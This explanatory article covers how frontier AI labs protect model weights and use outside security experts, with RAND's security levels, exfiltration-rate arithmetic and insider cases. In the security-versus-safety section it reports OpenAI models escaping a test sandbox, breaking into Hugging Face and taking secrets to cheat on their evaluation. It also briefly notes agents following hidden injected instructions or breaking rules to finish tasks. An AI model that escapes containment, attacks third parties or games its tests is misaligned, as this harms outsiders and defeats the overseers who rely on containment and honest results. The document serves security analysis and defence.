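# Outside security experts in frontier AI labs: what they are hired to do, on what terms, and what their work shows

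## What a frontier AI lab protects and whom it brings in

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs have their own security staff and also bring in outside security experts, who are people or organisations that test, certify, investigate or advise on a lab's security without being employed by it.

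Companies were hiring auditors to certify data centres and hackers to break into corporate networks long before anyone trained a large language model, and much of what these experts do at an AI lab is the same as at any software company. But a lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, a set of files that a thief can copy and run, and some of the models it keeps can now hack into computer systems.

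### What there is to protect

Most of the worry is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND, an American research institute that has drawn up a scale of security levels for labs, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, lists computing power, collected and processed data, and algorithmic improvements as the ingredients that go into them. Someone who copies the weights skips the training and may get the use of the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, although a large model still needs a lot of specialised hardware to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

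Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The evidence comes from open-weight models, which companies release on purpose. A hosting site can remove such a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, rehost it or pass it on. The developer also cannot make anyone who holds a copy install a fix, whereas a fix to a model on the lab's own servers reaches every user at once.

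Someone who steals the weights can also get around the model's safeguards. A lab trains its model to refuse certain requests, and runs filters and monitoring on its own machines. Running the model elsewhere avoids the filters and monitoring. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training on harmful examples (fine-tuning) can undo them. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data beforehand can resist this ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce useful ability. An attacker with a copy could also search for weaknesses unobserved, for as long as they liked, and then try them on the lab's live model.

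How much a thief gains depends on how far ahead the stolen model is. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a thief could wait and download something similar for free. That seems a decent reason not to panic about the theft of an ordinary chatbot. But if a model can find unknown flaws in software, most of its value to a thief is a head start of some months over the people who have to repair those flaws.

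Research methods have less clear boundaries than model weights. They include training code, recipes for preparing data, and the results of failed experiments, and a departing employee can remember a fair amount of this. Losing these methods helps a rival build its next several models, while losing the weights exposes only one.

Unreleased models need their own protection because they are often more capable than any model on sale, and their refusals may be turned down so that testers can see what the models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do harm without reaching an outside customer, and argues that outside checks should cover what a company uses internally.

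Labs also protect customer data, which includes what users type, the files they upload, their billing records, and the digital keys that let their software connect to the lab's. The keys can do more damage than the rest. In October 2026, criminals twice accessed data held by Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, the coding company Cursor, a Fireworks customer, later said that the attacker had obtained an access key Cursor had given to Fireworks, and had then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious software extension. The outlet also reported that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had their personal details.

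The assets a frontier AI lab needs to protect now include the environments in which it trains and tests its models, which used to be treated as routine infrastructure. The most important are sandboxes, isolated computing environments that a program under test should be unable to leave. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in a technical report that it had missed several signs of its models breaking out of their test environments before the models attacked another company.

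### Security and safety

Security means keeping people and programs from getting into or out of a system, so a stolen password is a security problem. Safety concerns what a model does when somebody uses it, such as giving false medical information. Different people test for each, and a lab could hold every security certificate and still sell an unsafe model.

The July 2026 attack that followed OpenAI's missed warnings was both a safety and a security failure, because two OpenAI models did something nobody had authorised and the sandbox failed to contain them. OpenAI was measuring how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack. It had reduced their refusals, a safety measure, to see their full ability, which left only the sandbox, a security measure, to contain them. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the sandbox had one narrow opening,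 an internal service for installing software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the open internet. OpenAI disclosed that they then broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and took secret information that they could use to cheat on the test.

### The kinds of outsider

A lab's statement that "outside experts have reviewed our security" is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of experts they were. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind. Individual contracts vary, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms.

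| Outsider | Question it answers | Who usually pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification auditor | Do the company's controls meet a published standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001? | The lab | Anyone may learn of the certificate or report; customers get the detail, often under a confidentiality agreement |
| Penetration tester | What weaknesses can a skilled attacker find in these agreed systems in this agreed time? | The lab | The lab's security team; sometimes customers, in summary |
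| Red team | Could a real attacker reach a particular goal, and would the defenders notice? | The lab | Security leaders and senior management |
| Bug-bounty researcher | Is there a flaw here that nobody has reported yet? | The lab, per valid finding | The lab; sometimes the public, after the repair |
| Cyber evaluator | How well can this model hack? | The lab, or the evaluator's own funders | The lab; the public gets a summary, often in the document that accompanies a model's release |
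| Research institute that designs defences | What would it take to stop a given class of attacker? | Governments and foundations | Mostly anyone |
| Incident investigator | What happened, how far did it go, and is it over? | The company that suffered the breach | That company and its lawyers; often police and regulators; customers in summary |
| Board adviser | Is management handling the security risk sensibly? | The lab | The board |
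| Embedded assessor | Do the lab's practices look the same from inside as the lab describes them? | Varies with the contract | The lab; the public, after any redactions the contract allows |
| Government institute | Does this model, or a weakness in this lab, threaten national security? | Taxpayers | The government and the lab; the public gets a selection |

The same firm can appear in more than one row. Fireworks hired Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to investigate its breaches, and according to Greig it is also working with Palo Alto Networks to strengthen its defences. This is sensible in an emergency because the investigators already know the weaknesses, but it also means that nobody independent has yet checked the repairs.

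The lab pays for most of the work, but who sees the findings matters at least as much. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give their full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version. Current practice is looser, and when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer has considerable influence over its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

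### Why not leave it to the lab's own staff

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says its members use outside assessors to confirm a lab's own results, test the same claims by different methods, and add expertise or capacity that the lab is short of. The Forum was describing safety assessments, but its reasoning applies well enough to certification and break-in tests.

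The most mundane reason to hire outsiders is that some skills are scarce. A lab might need an expert in a particular chip's firmware, or in how intelligence services recruit employees, for three weeks. Outside experts are scarce too. The Forum concedes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

People who built a system also tend to share the assumptions behind it. An outsider might have helped OpenAI catch the warnings it missed, but would have needed access to the right logs at the right moment and could have misread them too.

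Customers also want assurance beforehand from somebody other than the seller, because they cannot inspect a data centre themselves and may learn of trouble late. Fireworks dates the second intrusion to October 24. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, says it heard of an incident on November 2 and learned only on November 6 that attackers might have reached its customers' data. Regulators and insurers want outside assurance for much the same reason. Brundage and colleagues argue that published information rarely contains enough detail to provide it, and that third parties are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from more demand. The Forum leans the other way, insisting that outside assessments complement internal work and cannot replace it, but it doesn't think a lab's own word is always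 enough either.

The last reason labs bring in outsiders is that some outsiders know things about attackers that a lab cannot learn by hiring more staff. Governments have classified intelligence about who is attacking whom, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers do not have the same access to it. Commercial investigators have a smaller advantage because they see attacks on many victims, each of whom would see only its own case. According to Greig, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, worked on multiple cases in 2026 in which criminals hijacked companies' paid access to language models and ran up fraudulent charges that could exceed $100,000 in a day.

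### The public record on weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

For frontier labs, that finding still appears to hold in mid-November 2026. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Fireworks, which hosts models but is not a frontier lab. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the company confirmed its early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Inc. Russia also lists model weights among the data that Fireworks reported as compromised in its November 9 statement. Neither Bloomberg nor Greig mentions weights by name, although an incomplete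 model would presumably consist of them.

The claim that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights is now doubtful unless it is limited to thefts from frontier labs. The stolen material may be worth little to anyone else. Notion, for example, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the changes customers made by training the models on their own data would be secret.

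The lack of recorded thefts from frontier labs is weak evidence that their weights are secure, because it mostly rules out thieves who were careless or wanted attention. Copying leaves the original in place, so a lab may never notice a theft, and a lab that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. A thief who offered the model for sale might be found out, but an intelligence service would have no reason to sell it. Researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another, though making a model's identifying marks survive later modification is an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

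Many headlines about stolen American models are actually about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on many answers from someone else's. US agencies reported that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American frontier models since at least late 2024, according to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026). An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calling the practice theft. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 30, 2026 post on disrupting one such campaign.

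An imitator who uses customer accounts to copy a model gets one that behaves somewhat like the original, but does not get the weights. The lab can close the accounts involved, whereas it could not disable a stolen copy of them. A rival that can learn this much through a customer account also has less reason to attempt a break-in, which may partly explain why so few thefts of weights are known.

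## Theft of model weights: attackers, attack paths and security levels

No theft of model weights from a frontier lab has been confirmed, so nobody can work out from past cases how much protection the weights need. Labs and their assessors rely on expert judgement instead, and much of their vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Dan Lahav, one of its six authors, heads the security firm Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs in 2024.

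### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies. The rest included six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. So the companies that would have to meet the security levels had a lot of influence over them, though researchers who didn't interview lab staff would have known little about how labs handle weights.

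RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), a scale that combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. OC1 covers amateurs and hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professionals making a moderate effort. OC3 covers crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the everyday work of leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to an effort by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency might spend an OC4 effort on one lab and an OC5 effort on another.

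The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that never became public.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system through a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy. A fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation and flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The cost of an attack varies enormously. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that lets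 an attacker control a device remotely, and the list also includes a military takeover.

The researchers scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. In an example from the press release issued with the report (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

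These figures estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several steps remain, so an 80 percent chance of exploiting the software does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing the weights. Attackers can also try more than once, and ten independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each give about an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

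RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and they agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from things like a machine's timing or radio emissions. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The estimates for OC5 therefore depend heavily on statements from experts who cannot show their evidence.

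### The five security levels

A security level (SL) is the protection that RAND thinks a system needs against the attacker class of the same number. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and adds measures against attacks that first become feasible for its attacker class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights, access logs, multifactor login, software updates within about two weeks |
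| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, an outside penetration test, a bug-bounty programme |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few centrally managed copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
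| SL5 | A top state's highest-priority operations (OC5) | Weights in a completely isolated network or purpose-built tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, no one working alone with the system, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. Higher security levels require more independent layers because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and RAND wants the weights to stay safe even if the state successfully exploits several of them at once.

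Up to SL3, a lab can rely mostly on good software, carefully run. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It wants the critical protections built into special hardware, which may mean changing how a lab sets up its data centres. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the missing defences might take about five years.

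The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The contents of SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals.

### How an assessor uses the scale

An outside assessor first agrees with the lab on which attacker the lab wants to stop, because security can only be judged against a particular attacker. For example, a lab might choose OC3 and believe it has reached SL3.

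The assessor then needs to find every copy of the weights, including backups. RAND considers five places where a lab might use them: training, research, internal deployment, the public service, and a customer's own premises. The search is tedious, but an attacker who steals a forgotten copy can bypass the protections on all the others. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

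For each copy of the weights, the assessor works backwards from the file, asking which machines can read it, which accounts control those machines, who can change the code they run, who supplied the equipment, and who can enter the room. The 38 attack vectors are a decent checklist for this. Strong defences on one path do not make up for a weakness on another, so a lab with excellent network defences is still insecure if its server room is unlocked.

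The next step is testing, because controls are often weaker in practice than on paper. RAND warns, for example, about systems that let an engineer force through a change to sensitive code even when the lab requires two people to approve it. RAND also wants testers to try each independent layer of security as if the others had already failed, and to count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

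The outside experts should give the lab a list of attacks that would still work and the class of attacker that could mount them. One likely route is through research tools. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings reads the full weights, and SL3 permits that freely only on an isolated network. If researchers run these tools on ordinary connected machines, the lab falls short of SL3 however good its firewall is. Management can then isolate the tools, rewrite them or accept the risk, but it shouldn't describe the lab as SL3 with a small exception, because the exception is a way to copy the weights.

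### How long it takes to copy a model

The large size of model weights is one of defenders' few natural advantages. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that their size makes covert copying harder. Egress controls, which limit what or how much may leave a network, take advantage of this.

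The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights out of a lab is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second transfers that in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. If the lab limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days. A thief who first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size needs 2.3 days at that slower speed.

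Shrinking the file fourfold is plausible. RAND notes that models can perform decently at four bits per parameter, which would halve this file, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the nominal size. On that assumption, a thief could copy the model over the slower connection in about 22 hours.

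Such a limit extends the theft from an evening to several days, which helps if someone is monitoring the traffic and can cut the connection. Otherwise the thief can just wait, and RAND observes that most advanced intruders stay in a network undetected for years.

A limit has to be much lower to stop theft on its own. For SL4, RAND suggests capping the total data leaving over all connections at about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, and enforcing the cap with hardware such as low-capacity cables. For the 1-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem. A full copy would take 20 years to leave, and a copy a tenth of the size would take two.

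But a lab also has to send answers to its customers. If each customer receives 100 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, that is 3.2 kilobits per second, and the SL4 cap would let a site serve four people at once. Serving ten thousand would take 32 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled that connection could take the whole model in under three days. A lab could compress the text or spread customers over many sites with separate caps, but these measures would have to cut each site's traffic enormously to keep it under the cap.

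This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and expected them to barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. The first group has a good case for a research cluster, which needs to send out very little data, and the second group has a good case for a busy public service. Thiergart and colleagues make physical bandwidth caps central to their design, but say a lab needs other controls wherever the model is not much larger than the outputs it has to send.

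Researchers' allowances can also be combined to steal a model. For SL3, for example, RAND suggests letting approved researchers take out 1 gigabyte a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief would need 83 years to remove our one-terabyte model through one stolen account, but only 20 months through all 50, or two months for a copy a tenth of the size. The 50 allowances total 60 percent of the model's size per year, while RAND suggests less than 1 percent for the same interface. The percentage would be lower for a larger model, but a lab clearly has to calculate the total across all its accounts.

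This arithmetic assumes that the weights leave through the rate-limited connection, but somebody might carry out a disk or find a backup on another network. An attacker who already holds an encrypted copy needs only the key, which may be 256 bits long and would pass through any of these limits almost instantly. Rate limits also do little to protect research methods, some of which fit into a short message. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate set of levels for research methods.

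### The main controls

The simplest defence is to keep few copies. At SL2, a lab bans weights from laptops and tracks the copies on its servers. At SL3, it keeps them in a few managed places, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any new full copy. This is less convenient for researchers, who can no longer duplicate a model whenever an experiment would run better somewhere else.

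RAND also recommends that few accounts have access to the weights. For SL3, it suggests at most 100 people who can run their own code against the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. Some of the experts thought these limits were too high and that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

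Better interfaces ease that dispute, since most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A researcher can send the model an input and receive an output without access to the weights file. But the interface also needs careful design. If a function returns a single weight on request, a program could copy a trillion-weight model by calling it a trillion times.

A cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default allows only approved outgoing connections. An intruder cannot simply upload files to a server of their choice. But the block does not limit how much data goes to an approved destination, and each approved service is a possible way out. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped through the one service their sandbox allowed.

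Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while a chip is using them. A lab can encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers, and whoever controls the server may then be able to read them. With confidential computing, the chip has a sealed area that generates its own encryption key and never releases it. The chip runs only programs with an approved signature, decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and releases only the answer. It can also prove cryptographically what it is running, so that other machines can check before they send it anything secret.

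RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production on the graphics chips that run AI models and offered no protection against physical attack. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip cannot shut out the rest of the server by itself. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, and current products cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak information that none of them would leak alone. An assessor who reads "we use confidential computing" in a lab's security document therefore has to ask which attacks the particular chip resists.

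### What Anthropic says it has done

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large hardening effort that began at Anthropic in early April 2026. Anthropic says its security team set the whole company a single goal, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company gives three reasons: Claude Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the use of AI agents inside the company had outgrown the usual access controls and monitoring, and new infrastructure was appearing too fast for a security operation of fixed capacity to keep up.

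Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolation of its workloads, and improved monitoring of individual machines. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

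Taking that many engineers off products is expensive, which makes the account more believable than a statement of principles would be. The account also suggests that some fairly basic protections were incomplete before April. Almost two years earlier, RAND had listed reducing the number of people with authorised access among eight urgent priorities, and thought that labs could manage most of the list within about a year. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts still have access, claim a RAND level for the result, or cite any outside check of this work.

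Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers "Model weight security" under the defences against chemical and biological weapons. This placement makes sense because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's filters, but the section is less than a page long, which leaves little room for anything an outsider could test. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It has an appendix on weight security. Anthropic revised that appendix partly because of a British government hacking test that summer, according to the interpretation in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

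### Which attackers to plan for

RAND's security levels describe roughly what a lab needs to stop a given attacker. Most of the argument is about which attacker a lab should aim to stop, which the levels don't specify.

Labs usually tie security to capability, so that a more dangerous model gets stronger protection. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, was meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not the most capable state groups or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cites RAND's scale, and its 2025 version recommended SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

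The critics' charge that no lab plans to withstand a determined state is too strong if taken literally, because Google DeepMind has recommended that level of security for some future model. But a recommendation is not a funded plan to build the defences. RAND made a milder criticism in 2024, warning that sufficient security would take far more investment than labs seemed likely to make. It also doubted that labs would develop the most advanced measures unless somebody pressed them to.

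The usual objection to such security is that it costs too much and slows research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that shutting down part of a cluster to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time. The loss of research speed is harder to measure than these costs. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the costs and benefits varied widely.

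A state may want to steal a model that speeds up AI research or finds software flaws even if open models will soon match it, because the theft gives the state a head start. Another reply a lab can make, that the state would gain little from such a theft, is therefore equally weak for both kinds of model.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is making the most concrete attempt to bring the cost down. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for it. The group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask labs to promise that they will. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because a lab that has not prepared them cannot buy them in an emergency.

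The draft puts the lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Machines on that network that need to read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building and running only software that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Anything over the limit, including a copy of the model for another site, must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, and they ask for creative solutions. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

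Their answer to the cost objection is that they write mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research, where more of a model's value comes from work inside the company and less from serving customers. Cutting a model off from the internet ruins a chatbot, but it does less harm to a model that runs experiments in the same building. It is unclear whether labs will give up that much public revenue.

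The contributors acknowledged in the draft include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; and Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer. So people at Anthropic and OpenAI have thought about state attackers. But the acknowledgement does not imply that they endorse the draft, and it places no obligation on either lab. Under the six-month switch, a lab that waited for proof of a serious attempt might not start the clock until after its weights had been stolen.

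Others want governments to do more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre, buildable now with proven technology, for running finished models. It would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so a lab that changes its software every day could hardly do its research there. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

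The security levels are becoming more formal than RAND first intended. RAND wrote in 2024 that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that security teams should use them to inform their decisions. It also warned that a very prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs. In July 2026 the agenda of a workshop on AI data-centre security at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", the Task Force's SL5 requirements and a government framework for a data-centre standard. A published standard would make labs easier to compare and give auditors definite requirements to check. Its drafters would first have to agree on what to include, and even for SL3 some of RAND's experts wanted slightly stricter requirements and others slightly looser ones.

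## Insider access: employees, contractors and AI agents

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, who has authorised access to a lab's systems and could misuse that access or lose control of it to someone else. The definition therefore covers many people who mean the lab no harm.

A researcher who copies training code for a rival is the easy case, because she had permission to read the code but not to pass it on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's July 2026 report on protecting research methods, makes the same distinction. It applies "without authorization" to the transfer of the material, whether or not the thief's login was valid.

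Assessors count it as insider risk when an outside criminal hijacks an honest employee's account, because the damage depends on what the account can reach. The remedies differ from those for a dishonest employee, because a background check does nothing to stop a hijacker but a hardware security key might.

A lab may give contractors the same access as employees while knowing less about them. Another company may have vetted them, and they may work for several clients on laptops the lab doesn't manage. Outside security experts also become insiders once a lab gives them accounts.

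An AI agent is a program that uses a model to run commands, read files and carry out long tasks by itself. An agent with company credentials can misuse them by mistake, because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document it reads, or because breaking a rule helps it finish a task. "Anyone" should therefore be changed to "anyone or anything", and a lab can accept that change without deciding whether an agent has intentions.

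### The exception in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders". Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the May 2025 document that set out the standard, defined them as people who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An engineer whose job involved those systems met the definition regardless of skill at theft. The standard still covered insiders without such access.

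The argument against the exception goes like this:

1. Many people fall under it, because much of the technical work at a lab involves systems that process weights.
2. Outsiders can take over an insider's account.
3. So the exception also lets in outsiders, including the criminal groups that Anthropic designed the standard to stop.

The first premise is plausible, since the definition includes people who could merely ask for access, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it because the company has not published the number. The second premise is solid. The experts RAND consulted for its report on research methods rated social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and exposed credentials as feasible even for amateurs. The risk also rises sharply with the number of accounts. If each account independently had a 1 percent chance of being taken over in a year, a lab with 100 such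 accounts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one takeover.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the wording. The exception is defined by the kind of attacker, so a criminal group using an employee's password is still an attacker Anthropic had promised to stop. Some defences, such as checking that the login comes from a company laptop, also work against a hijacker but not against the account's owner.

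The objection is stronger in practice. Once an outside attacker controls an employee's laptop during a working session, the remaining defences are mostly those that would also stop a dishonest employee. If the lab neglected those defences because of the exception, the attacker benefits. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of the standard did list some such defences, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. These controls partly answer the objection, but an outside expert would have to test them to know how much.

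Anthropic's policy excluded the best-resourced state programmes because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reason does not fit insiders well, since a disgruntled engineer has no state weapons programme and could sell the weights to someone who would gain a lot from them. For insiders, Anthropic said it would extend its protections as it prepared for the next level, ASL-4, which is reasonable as a temporary admission that the work was unfinished.

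A lab relying on Anthropic's exception shouldn't claim to have reached RAND's SL3. RAND puts insiders in the same attacker class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Its example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team, who would very likely fall under the exception.

### Two thefts from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The stolen secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train models, rather than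 model weights.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing GPU and TPU trade secrets* describes trial exhibits showing that he copied data from source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him evade detection. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

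A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge also ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

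In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

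Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). If so, Google may have lost little, but its security had already failed because the files were in an account it did not control.

The other well-documented case is older and involves Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving programme. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected internal server. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Neither man needed to break into anything. Both took files, and copying files leaves traces, so court records probably undercount people who left with what they remembered.

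### Reviewing insider risk from outside

An outside review of weight theft risk starts by listing who can reach the weights. The lab's official access list may leave out people who can restore a backup, reset a colleague's password or grant themselves permission. An administrator who never works with the models may be able to do all three.

Next the lab removes standing access, meaning permission that stays on even when nobody is using it. Staff request access for a stated task and it expires after some hours, so a hijacked account usually has no useful access. The assessor should look at which requests were refused. If none were refused in six months, the approvers are probably not reading them.

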